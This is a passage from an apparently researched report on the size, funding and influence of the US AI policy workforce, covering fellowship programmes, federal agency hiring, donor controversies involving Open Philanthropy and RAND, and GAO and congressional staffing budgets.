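Former fellows matter more in the long run, but the evidence about them is weak. The Horizon Institute for Public Service said in its call for 2027 that more than 90% of its alumni had moved into full-time jobs in policy or government. A year earlier it gave a figure of 100%, which also counted graduate study. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, also found in an undated evaluation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, that every fellow who had finished by then had stayed in policy or public service.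 Several current and former fellows told its staff that Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge considered it too early to judge the effect on fellows' careers.

These figures mainly describe the first job. They don't give a retention rate, which is the share of fellows still working in policy at a stated time after the fellowship. Someone who joined a Senate committee in 2023 and left for a technology company in 2025 might well be counted as a success. Horizon also has an interest in reporting a high number, and no independent body appears to have checked it.

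Taking the 90% at face value gives an upper estimate for Horizon in late 2026. If no one from 2025 renewed, all of the 80 or so earlier fellows have finished:

35 in post + 90% of 80 = 107

If everyone from 2025 renewed, more people are in post and fewer have left:

58 in post + 90% of 57 ≈ 109

The total therefore depends much more on retention than on renewals, which hardly change it. At a 60% retention rate, which GovAI reported for its own alumni after a year, the same calculations give totals of 83 and 92. Horizon has probably put or kept between 80 and 110 people in policy work. If a third of them specialise in biosecurity, as in the first class, between 55 and 75 work on AI. Think tanks already list many of those people as staff.

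TechCongress uses a narrower measure, the number of fellows who go on to full-time jobs as congressional staff. By the end of the 2025 fellowships, it had placed 130 people, and 35 of them had taken such jobs. That is 27%, below the one-third in the Knight Foundation's plan, although five of the 14 fellows from 2025 (36%) became staff. Earlier in the year, TechCongress had reported 123 people placed and 30 who became staff. No new cohort is known to have started between the two reports, so the count of people placed may not be exact.

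Horizon's 90% and TechCongress's 35, just over a quarter of its fellows, can't be compared directly as retention figures, because only Horizon's figure includes fellows who move to a federal agency or a think tank.

TechCongress accounts for at most 50 people in Congress, counting 15 current fellows and 35 former ones, some of whom may have left. When the program began in 2015, only seven of 3,500 legislative staff had any formal training in technology, according to the Knight Foundation's announcement. Fifty people would be about 1.4% of that 3,500, but well below 1% of all congressional staff, a group several times larger that includes people who answer letters, manage schedules and run offices in members' home districts. Horizon would add only about five people from a cohort of 35 if two in every 15 fellows still went to Congress, as in 2022.

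The fellows are technologists of all kinds. Of the five 2025 fellows who became staff, only Sandagata and Ilona Bodnar, who joined the Senate's homeland security committee, have AI listed in their new jobs. The other three cover subjects such as consumer protection, defence technology and export controls, where AI may come up often or hardly at all.

### Programmes that train people without placing them

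Training fellowships are cheaper and can reach more people than placement fellowships, but they do not create a post. Horizon runs both kinds, so its Career Accelerator offers the clearest contrast with its placement fellowship. The Accelerator is a nine-month, part-time online programme whose participants must find their own jobs. They get a mentor from the policy world and personal career advice, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026).

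Horizon committed about $400,000 in career grants to the more than 60 participants in the programme's first two cohorts. The maximum grant is $100,000, but the average is under $7,000 per participant, a small fraction of the cost of a fellow in Washington. Horizon wants to take at least 100 to 150 people a year. One former participant credited the programme with starting their policy career within months rather than years. This testimonial is encouraging, but it comes from Horizon's own advertising, and the share of participants in policy jobs a year later would be better evidence.

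Other programmes teach people who already work in politics. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) runs a boot camp on AI for congressional staff. The Foundation for American Innovation has a fellowship for conservatives, and Horizon recently launched an AI Policy Leadership Network. An aide may know far more about AI after a boot camp but still spend the same tenth of her week on it. Her boss then gets better advice, but the AI policy workforce doesn't grow.

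The two kinds of programme also draw on each other. In August 2026 Horizon and the Foundation for American Innovation planned a three-day workshop in Washington for people considering a career in AI policy. Horizon was meanwhile advertising the Accelerator to that summer's interns in a newsletter's guide to Washington, *How to make the most of your summer in DC* (Gordon 2026). In an interview for the same newsletter, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, gave a reason to recruit beyond the usual candidates. He argued, without offering data, that engineers who were optimistic about technology went into business and the pessimists went into policy. He also thought that engineers tend to expect laws to work like code and forget that an attorney general may read a definition differently from its author. That is a fair argument for teaching technologists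 about government before they start to draft bills.

### Hiring, cuts and new hiring in federal agencies

Federal agencies can also recruit technologists themselves. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI started a hiring drive called the National AI Talent Surge. In 2024 the US Digital Corps, an early-career federal fellowship run by the General Services Administration (GSA), took on 70 fellows from more than 2,000 applications, according to GSA. More than 40 of them were to work on AI projects. Another federal programme, the Presidential Innovation Fellows, recruited its first class devoted entirely to AI (GSA, *Presidential Innovation Fellows launches first cohort focused exclusively on Artificial Intelligence*).

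Most of these people probably fall outside the AI policy workforce, since the Digital Corps brings in technologists to do technical work in agencies. The announcements do not separate engineering posts from policy posts, so adding all 40 to a count of policy staff would inflate it. TechCongress' *AI Safety Fellowship* was closer to policy but small relative to the federal government. It aimed to place several mid- to late-career technologists in agencies to help carry out the executive order.

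The AI hiring drive lost its legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Agencies then dismissed thousands of recent recruits, who had little job protection, so people hired during the drive were more vulnerable than most. GSA also closed 18F, its in-house team of software developers. There seems to be no public tally of how many AI specialists left, or how many of those had worked on policy.

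In December 2025 the same administration announced the US Tech Force, which was to place about 1,000 technologists in government for two-year terms. It is mainly an engineering programme, like the Digital Corps before it. If it fills every position, the government could have more AI engineers than in 2024 but fewer people who work on AI rules.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the federal office closest to AI policy in the strict sense. Its staff test the most capable models and advise the government on the results. They count as AI policy workers even when their daily work is technical, because officials can use those results to decide what to do about a model. Paul Christiano, who previously led model alignment work at OpenAI, is its head of AI safety.

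CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest is half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The UK's AI Security Institute has nearly six times the money and more than three times the staff. Transformer gives no headcount for CAISI, but at GovAI's 2025 cost of about $215,000 per full-time worker, $15 million would pay for about 70 people. The real number is probably lower, since model testing also requires a lot of expensive computing.

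CAISI's staff have also had little say over some of the decisions they were there to inform. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. CAISI had apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the government restricted their export, but its results seem to have had little influence on that decision.

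A bill before the House Science Committee would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its funding by $5 million to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed the committee to propose. At GovAI's staffing costs, the increase would pay for about 23 more people. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected that CAISI would use the money to do much the same work as now, "but maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

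## Who pays for the fellows and programmes, and the dispute over influence

Donors pay the fellows, so a fellow costs the host office almost nothing. Critics argue that the donors get influence over AI policy in return. The fellowship organisations reply that Congress and the agencies choose the fellows and decide what they work on.

### The donors and their grants

Horizon's largest known donors are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who fund both Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy provided Horizon's first $2.9 million, and Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. A mid-level fellow costs about $150,000 a year, so the 2023 money would pay for nearly 80 fellows for a year, although Horizon also has staff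 and other programmes to fund.

The Silicon Valley Community Foundation has passed on millions more. It manages money for wealthy individuals, who advise it on where to give, so its name on a grant does not reveal the original donor.

Moskovitz has publicly identified with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to do good. Many of its members believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and Open Philanthropy has a grantmaking programme devoted to that risk.

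RAND has received more than Horizon. Open Philanthropy's five dated gifts to RAND total $27 million, and a list of grants from Open Philanthropy includes another $5 million with no date. The undated grant may be the July 2024 support that Good Ventures mentions in its record of the August 2024 gift, in which case RAND has received at least $32 million.

| Donor | Recipient | Known sum | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
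| Open Philanthropy | Horizon | $2.9m | not given |
| Good Ventures | Horizon | $11.8m | 2023 |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | Horizon | millions, no exact figure | several years |
| Open Philanthropy | RAND | $16m | 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy | RAND | $8.5m | 2024 |
| Open Philanthropy | RAND | $2.5m | 2025 |
| Open Philanthropy | RAND | $5m | not given, possibly 2024 |
| Romesh Wadhwani | CSIS | $5m committed | 2023 |
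| Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI | AAAS's AI fellows | about 35% of the programme's funds | 2023 |
| National Science Foundation and Department of Energy | Future of Privacy Forum | not given | 2024 |

The table leaves out foundations concerned mainly with discrimination, privacy or jobs, as well as company gifts to think tanks. It therefore can't show what share of the field's money comes from donors worried about catastrophic risk.

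Government grants have also caused disputes. In 2025 Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the Future of Privacy Forum of using federal grants to promote AI laws in the states. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* describes the forum's comments to regulators and its work with state legislators, but cites no spending records that connect the grants to either.

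In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST, the standards agency that was setting up the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. They feared that some of the outside research the institute could fund with public money would be poor. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) reports that they described findings in the field as "often self-referential" and asked for a briefing on how the institute would award grants.

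### Politico's reports on Horizon and AAAS

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senator Chuck Schumer was then leading the Senate's work on AI. His three main partners, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related subject, according to Lazzaro's (2023) Fortune article, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI developers, had another fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

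Those placements are documented. Politico also described the fellows as part of a network pushing Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks, and reported critics' fears that this would distract Congress from more immediate rules. Politico was inferring what the fellows achieved, and Lazzaro's account includes no bill or clause that a fellow changed.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, suspected that licensing would also help large companies. She argued that only a few of them could meet the requirements, including companies in Open Philanthropy's network.

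Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that his organisation was separate from Horizon and had no say in screening, training or placing fellows. His reply appears in *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a hostile article in The New American, a partisan magazine. Levine also said that Horizon's founders began the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy and worked that way until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows themselves. The separation was therefore much weaker for the first class, which joined when the fellowship still carried Open Philanthropy's name.

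Politico's second investigation, in December 2023, looked at the AI fellows AAAS had sent to Congress. Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI supplied about 35% of that programme's money, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. That is roughly the cost of two of the six fellows. AAAS said the rest came from scientific foundations, non-profits and individuals. Politico considered the companies' share unusual because the federal government and scientific foundations pay for most of AAAS's other technology programmes.

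Some of the six had also worked for technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, according to Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023). This makes the companies' possible influence harder to trace, because a former Google engineer who follows AAAS's rule against favouring funders may still share Google's view of a bill.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Later that December, Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts for President Biden's executive order on AI, especially for Section 4. That section required companies building the most capable models to give the government information about their work, including safety test results. Politico's account gave RAND a larger role than its president, Jason Matheny, had described at an internal meeting in October, when he said RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls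 and an executive action he expected the following week.

RAND replied that it had made initial recommendations for some of the provisions. Its spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said that RAND exists to research important topics and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). Think tanks often send draft language to officials, so the two accounts differ mainly over how much RAND wrote.

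In September 2024, Cruz, then the Commerce Committee's senior Republican, wrote to Matheny asking RAND to explain its role in the order, name everyone who had advised the government on it, and identify staff paid by another organisation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He also asked for a list of meetings, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). The deadline was 27 September, but RAND does not appear to have published an answer.

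Cruz's letter put Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts to RAND at $16 million, which matches the donor's records. It also pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks earlier. This overlap is decent evidence that the White House and RAND agreed, but the White House could have reached the same conclusions without RAND or taken them from Alstott's public testimony.

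Cruz was wrong, however, to call Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, since its money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. Cruz's evidence that Matheny helped oversee Anthropic through its Long-Term Benefit Trust was an announcement that was already a year old.

Matheny had discretion over the gifts, so Open Philanthropy did not need to approve each study. But it explained its first gift partly by praising his earlier work on technology and security, and a donor who trusts the head of an organisation has little need to give instructions. RAND's AI centre, CAST, says that much of its research is "independently initiated and supported by donors". Private money lets its researchers study questions that no government client has asked about, which is valuable, but it also makes the choice of donor more important.

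### Borrowed staff in federal agencies

Cruz had already begun to ask about fellows in federal agencies. In July 2024 he asked four agencies whether staff on loan from outside organisations had done some of the work the order required. Agencies had said in April that they had met the order's deadlines so far, but they had hired only 150 people into AI roles. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* presents his questions as an inquiry into technology companies, but the two donors it names are individuals, Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

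Nobody knows how many such people there were. Agencies don't have to report these loans to the government's central personnel office. The Government Accountability Office found in 2022 that the personnel office lacked the data to track them, as Axios' *Scoop* (2024) noted. In his letter to the Commerce Department, also published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz asked for every borrowed worker's title, office and duties, and for the share of time that the department's own staff with AI duties spent on AI. Full answers from the four agencies would have been close to a census of their AI workforce, but no such answers seem to be public.

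Cruz also asked the Justice Department to look into GovAI, because it had commented on American AI policy without registering as a foreign agent. GovAI told FedScoop it was aware of the request.

### Whether donors shape policy

Donors could shape policy without telling fellows what to do, by favouring people who share their concerns, teaching those concerns during training, or paying for staff on some subjects and not others. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that it was a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has a stake. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, has donors and fellows from across the political spectrum, and leaves the work to the host office.

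The evidence of donor influence is clearest in the choice of subjects. Everyone in the first class of fellows worked on either AI or biosecurity, and Open Philanthropy lists both fields under "Global Catastrophic Risks". The programme offered senators no free help with other subjects, such as housing policy. The host office controls a fellow's daily work, but this does not remove the donor's influence, because the donor has already decided which kinds of expert are available.

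Whether Horizon favours fellows with particular views is harder to judge. Its co-founder and its senior director for programmes both had ties to effective altruism through earlier work, and Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board. Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that the fellows hold a wide range of views, and some have published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI. Even so, people who already worry about AI may be more likely to apply.

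There is little evidence about how the fellows are trained. A list of the readings and speakers on Horizon's course would show whether it favours a particular view of AI risk.

The placements are fairly balanced between the parties. Horizon has placed nine fellows with Republican congressional offices and six with Democratic ones, according to the Examiner. Of the six AAAS fellows in 2023, two went to Republican senators, three to Democrats and one to the Senate Banking Committee. These figures are evidence against partisanship, but a donor who wants Congress to act on catastrophic risk would want fellows in both parties' offices.

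Export controls on advanced AI chips are the best test of whether fellows affect legislation, because many effective altruists support the controls and several fellows have worked on them. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act. The bill would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips, and senators later added it to their version of the annual defence bill. Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the act.

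The House Foreign Affairs Committee is another example. Horizon says one of its fellows there worked on "supporting export controls", and TechCongress fellows covered the subject for the committee in 2025 and 2026. In January 2026 the committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would let Congress block exports of AI chips to adversaries and would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for two years, according to Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026).

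Fellows may well have improved these bills, but the 42–2 vote on the second suggests that members had their own reasons to support it, and national security hawks also favour export controls. Offices that already care about the subject are also more likely to want a fellow who understands it, so fellows' work would match their hosts' bills even if the fellows had changed nothing.

Congress has continued to work on AI issues other than catastrophic risk. In the same month, the Senate unanimously passed a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. Meanwhile, according to Axios, the White House wanted the leading AI companies to succeed, and this largely overshadowed discussion of how to regulate them. Apart from export controls, donors worried about catastrophic risk had gained little federal legislation from their funding.

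The donors do not all want the same things. Nvidia helped pay for the AAAS fellows, while some Horizon fellows worked on rules that would limit Nvidia's sales. Heinrich and Rounds each had an AAAS fellow in 2023 as well as one paid by Open Philanthropy. AAAS fellows also work on subjects outside the main disputes over AI rules. Dan Turner-Evans, a neuroscientist in the AAAS 2024–25 AI cohort, was assigned to a Senate appropriations subcommittee to cover energy technologies and related uses of AI, according to UC Santa Cruz (2024).

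A stronger test would compare offices that received a fellow with similar offices that wanted one but did not get one. It would need dates, portfolios and a record of who drafted what. TechCongress publishes its fellows' hosts and subjects, but offices usually keep drafts private. Without those drafts, outsiders can see which subjects donors have funded fellows to work on, but not how much the fellows changed policy.

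### Company briefings and lobbying

Supporters argue that without fellowships, congressional offices would depend more on companies for technical advice. Transformer points out that companies already brief staff who lack expertise, and these briefings tend to favour the companies' interests.

The Innovative Future Collective, a non-profit, has paid for congressional aides to visit AI companies in San Francisco, London, New York and Los Angeles, according to Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026). The people involved in the group include lobbyists for OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

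Another industry non-profit flew a dozen aides to Austin as Congress prepared to consider AI legislation. The aides met executives and lobbyists from companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell, which wanted Congress to override state AI rules. They included staff of the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force (Shaw, 2026, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*).

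These trips show that companies have good access to influential aides, but they don't show that hosting a fellow would reduce that access, since an office can host a fellow and still send its staff to Austin. The AI Policy Leadership Network, which Horizon and the Foundation for American Innovation support, also takes policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million, according to Transformer. Good Ventures' 2023 grant to Horizon was about twice Anthropic and OpenAI's combined lobbying spending but less than half of Meta's. The comparison is rough because Meta and Google also lobby on subjects other than AI, and lobbying totals leave out other ways to gain influence. Axios suggests that political spending groups and company donations to President Trump's projects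 may now achieve more than traditional lobbying.

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, sees privately funded fellowships as broadly positive, especially if they persuade technical experts to stay in government, though he questions why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". TechCongress had 15 fellows in Congress in 2026. At Horizon's mid-level rate, Congress could employ the same number for about $2.25 million a year, well under half of what Anthropic and OpenAI spent on lobbying in 2025. But few members want to argue for the money, because voters often assume that Congress already has too many staff.

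## AI expertise employed by Congress and state legislatures

Most congressional staff who handle AI bills also cover other subjects. A bill usually starts with a legislative aide in a member's personal office, and committee staff take over when a committee considers it. Both can turn to non-partisan support agencies, which do research for the legislature. The two that matter most for AI are the Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

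### The path of an AI bill

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The nearly 270-page draft sets out how to govern the most capable AI models, according to Transformer. Offices rarely publish who drafted what, so the steps described here are the House's usual ones and may not match how this bill was written.

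An aide first works out what the member wants: which developers the rules should cover, what they must disclose, and who can fine them. Lawyers in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel turn those decisions into legal text. The lawyers don't choose the policy, so the aide has to settle questions such as how to define a frontier model. The aide also hears from companies, think tanks and agencies that want changes.

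After a member introduces a bill, it goes to one or more committees. Committee staff plan hearings, find witnesses, negotiate changes and prepare for the markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. They tend to know their subjects better than aides in personal offices, who cover whatever interests their boss. At a hearing in 2019 or 2020, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee heard that many of its expert staff had PhDs. Kelly (2026), a witness at a House appropriations hearing in March, called committees "the knowledge centers of Congress" and asked for more investment in their professional staff.

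GAO can comment on a bill before markup. Its experts advised on 17 draft bills in 2023 and 2024, for eight committees and the staff of five members, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). They answered one committee chair's request about an AI draft in less than 24 hours and advised another committee's staff for six months on several AI bills. GAO presents all 17 as AI legislation, but the subjects it lists include quantum cybersecurity training and preparedness for infectious disease, so some may have had little to do with AI policy. GAO also recommends witnesses and drafts questions for hearings.

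CRS analysts explain how a proposal would change existing law, answer members' questions in confidence and write a public summary of each bill. The summaries are thousands of bills behind, according to Wilson's *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, so an aide who needs to understand a rival 270-page bill may have to read it herself.

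### How many of these people work on AI

Personal offices and committees list their staff by name and title, which gives little indication of how much time anyone spends on AI. Counts of fellows leave out aides who handle AI but have never held a fellowship. The total staff of the Congressional Research Service is no better as a measure, because its analysts cover everything Congress legislates on. For a sense of scale, if each of the 535 members had one aide who spent a tenth of her week on AI, their time would add up to about 54 full-time equivalents.

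GAO publishes the most useful figures. Its science and technology team grew from 49 people to more than 100, as Transformer reported, but it passed 100 in fiscal year 2021 and has since become much larger.

| Fiscal year | Staff in GAO's science team | Added since the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 49 | not given |
| 2020 | 98 | 49 |
| 2021 | 116 | 18 |
| 2022 | 136 | 20 |
| 2023 | 157 | 21 |
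| 2024 | 166 | 9 |
| 2025 | 175 planned | 9 planned |

In 2019, GAO set up a team to give Congress more advice on science in general, and its staff include microbiologists, materials chemists and aerospace engineers. The team added 117 staff by 2024, 87 of them by the end of fiscal year 2022. That was two months before ChatGPT appeared, so AI's sudden prominence can't explain most of the growth.

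GAO doesn't say how many of the 166 work on AI, but the team's publications allow a rough estimate. By early 2025, the team had published 53 two-page briefings on new technologies, five about AI. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, the testimony of GAO's acting head (Brown, 2026), lists 44 technology assessments finished or begun since 2019, including eight with AI in the title. If staff time were divided in similar proportions, between 9% and 18% of the team would work on AI, or about 15 to 30 people.

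AI's share of the work has probably risen. Two of the six assessments GAO published in 2024 were about generative AI, which would imply 55 people working on AI, though six reports are a very small sample. Many of these studies deal with what AI can do in a particular field, such as drug development or flood forecasting, and only partly with how to regulate it. At a share of 9% to 18%, AI would account for only three to five of the 30 people the team added between 2022 and 2024.

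Other GAO teams also work on AI. Together they have produced more than 60 reports and other publications on it since 2018, many of them audits of how federal agencies use it. Brown told lawmakers that departures had left the information technology group, which contributes to these audits, "particularly hard hit", according to FedScoop. More than 120 employees across GAO accepted the first round of offers to retire early or leave with a payment, and about 45 more had applied for the next.

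The science team may never have reached 175, because GAO as a whole was shrinking. The agency had 3,556 full-time-equivalent staff in fiscal year 2025 and funding for 3,353 in 2026. Brown asked for $860 million for 2027, a 5.9% increase, but even that would pay for only 3,210. GAO's appropriation had barely changed since 2024, while pay and benefits had become more expensive.

The House Appropriations Committee's bill for 2027 would give GAO far less: $611.9 million, which is $200 million below the current level, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026). The committee's Democrats estimated that the cut would eliminate more than 1,000 jobs. GAO spends about $221,000 per FTE on staff, so cutting $200 million entirely from staff would remove about 900 people. The Democrats' estimate is a little high if they compared the bill with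 GAO's current budget, but reasonable if they compared it with the budget GAO requested.

GAO has investigated the Trump administration for withholding money that Congress approved, and Democrats called an earlier proposal to cut nearly half the agency's budget political retribution, as Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025) reported. The majority's summary, the House Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), describes its approach as "fiscally responsible". The earlier cut didn't become law, and GAO's appropriation for 2026 stayed at $811.9 million. The new proposal may fail too, but GAO's AI specialists could lose their jobs over a dispute that has little to do with technology.

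### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency devoted to studying technology for Congress, mainly for the heads of committees. Its reports ranged from quick responses to studies costing hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. Transformer puts the total at about 750 over 23 years, while the figure given at the House Science Committee hearing was 700. Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995, when the Republicans under Newt Gingrich wanted a smaller government. Sherry Boehlert, a Republican who defended OTA, argued that the public wanted Congress to do more with less, not "to do more knowing less". In its last year OTA cost $22 million, or about $45 million in today's money.

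### Proposals to rebuild it, and the case against them

Kevin Kosar and Zach Graves proposed a new version of OTA in a 2018 paper for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Graves now thinks it would cost nearly $100 million a year. That is more than twice the old office's inflation-adjusted cost, but only about 1.4% of the legislative branch's budget for 2026. GAO spends a total of about $270,000 per full-time-equivalent employee. At that rate, $100 million would pay for about 370 people. Most of them would work on technologies other than AI if the new office covered as many subjects as GAO's science team does. Graves also thinks the new office would have to work differently from the old one, because committees have less power than they did in the 1990s.

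The National Academy of Public Administration, which advises government on management, reached a more cautious conclusion in 2019. It favored strengthening CRS and GAO and adding a small advisory office, over strengthening the two bodies alone or creating a new agency. Congress could also give committees more money, or set up a separate office staffed by people who understand the costs and benefits of regulation.

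Opponents of a new agency can argue that GAO already does OTA's work. Persons, then GAO's chief scientist, defended his team against a critic by citing its technical advice and its prototypes involving AI. In 2025 GAO said it had "substantially closed" the gaps the National Academy of Public Administration had found. Between 2019 and early 2025 its science team published 32 technology assessments, 53 short briefings and 67 audit reports, or about 25 documents a year. OTA averaged a little over 30 a year. The difference is smaller than one might expect from the loss of a whole agency, though these counts don't measure length or quality.

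But GAO is assessing its own performance here, and some of its evidence is weak. Persons welcomed a calculation that GAO had returned $158 for every dollar of its budget. That figure covers the whole agency, whose savings come largely from audits of federal spending, so it is almost no help in judging the value of technology advice. Kosar told Transformer that the science team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA.

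GAO introduced its two-page briefings, which take about three months, because full assessments were too slow for Congress's needs. A new OTA that produced only long studies would often describe AI models that developers had already replaced. It would also be a small agency with few defenders, as the original OTA was when Congress closed it in 1995.

The case for a new office is stronger if GAO can't protect its scientists from cuts. If it can, the same money would probably produce results sooner at GAO, which already recruits scientists, checks their work and has relationships with committees. Either way, Congress would get more advice on AI but not necessarily better bills, because members would still need aides with time to read the advice.

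### Staff who bring AI tools into Congress

Other staff work on AI without making policy about it. They choose chatbots for congressional offices, check whether the software is secure and teach colleagues how to use it. Like engineers in federal agencies, they count as part of the AI policy workforce only if they also write the rules.

GAO's Innovation Lab has 15 people, including eight data scientists, all of whom are counted in the science team's total. They built a tool that finds and summarises instructions to GAO in new laws, and are testing an AI system that helps staff search for information. They also brief committees on AI governance, and the lab's work includes a widely used framework for holding agencies accountable for their use of AI. Some of their time therefore counts as policy work, though probably not most of it.

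The House has been introducing Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and Microsoft began training House staff on it in February 2026. The House's AI Center of Excellence has no dedicated staff or budget, according to Wilson. The Library of Congress asked for $5.4 million for an AI platform that the Congressional Research Service (CRS) could train on confidential congressional data. The acting librarian said CRS couldn't accept a single invented fact or bad citation. Wilson thought this standard would leave an expensive system unused, since no current AI model can meet it.

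Aubrey Wilson works for POPVOX Foundation, a non-profit that trains congressional staff to use AI. In testimony on the 2027 budget, she asked House appropriators for $1 million to create a Congressional Capacity and Technology Office, or C-TECH. Its first six staff would train members and aides, hold office hours and publish practical guides. Wilson also asked for $650,000 for eight support bodies to try out AI tools and $500,000 to speed up the House's security reviews, which can take more than a year.

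C-TECH would be useful, but it would not be a new Office of Technology Assessment. Its staff would help congressional aides use approved chatbots for tasks such as summarising the Great American AI Act, but would not advise them on whether the act's safety tests would work. At full strength, C-TECH would add six people to Congress, few, if any, of whom would work on AI policy.

The outcome of the request is unclear. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill on 20 May 2026 after considering 18 amendments. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026) describes those amendments without mentioning C-TECH. The committee did add language on recruiting and keeping congressional staff and on a project to improve how the House handles its correspondence. The full House had not voted on the bill by 30 July.

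### Why permanent staff grow slowly

A House member who hires an AI specialist must pay her from the same allowance that covers other aides, travel and mail. The House had $850.0 million for these allowances in fiscal year 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch*, or an average of about $1.9 million for each of its 441 offices. A specialist who cost $150,000, like a mid-level Horizon fellow, would use about 8% of the average office's allowance. The law also limits each House office to 18 permanent staff, so hiring an AI specialist could leave an office without an aide for another subject, such as health care.

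Senators have larger allowances, which totaled $645.4 million, an average of about $6.5 million each. The same specialist would use just over 2% of that average. This helps explain how Senator Cynthia Lummis could hire a former TechCongress fellow, although even his job combines AI with other subjects.

Committees would be the natural place for full-time AI specialists, but the House bill for 2027 would cut the budget of most House committees by 5.4%, or $10 million. The House had asked for a 14% increase for those committees. The bill would also raise members' allowances for their personal offices by 5.9%. It provides $10 million to renovate committee hearing rooms, enough to pay for more than 65 committee staff at $150,000 each.

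Pay is a problem even for offices with money. Transformer points out that the leading AI companies can offer salaries and shares that Congress couldn't match. Samuel Hammond gave the example of Nvidia, which employs many of the people who understand AI chips but also profits from selling them. An aide who becomes an expert on chip exports therefore becomes more attractive to the companies her boss wants to regulate.

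Departures make it harder to build expertise. If aides who handle AI stay for three years on average, a group of 60 has to replace 20 people every year to stay the same size. The new aides then have to learn the subject while working on bills. An election can remove a whole office at once, because personal staff lose their jobs when their member leaves. Committee staff can also lose their jobs when control of the chamber changes, since the parties usually divide committee budgets according to which one has the majority.

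The decline in congressional staff began long before ChatGPT. The R Street Institute's *Letter To Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* reports that total staffing in the legislative branch had fallen by 27% since 1989. The branch's budget has recovered since its low point in 2013, but it fell as AI became a major subject, from $7.407 billion in fiscal year 2023 to $7.258 billion in 2026 (both in 2026 dollars), according to the Congressional Research Service. Those totals also pay for the Capitol Police, building repairs and the Library of Congress, so policy staff compete with security for funding at a time of rising political violence.

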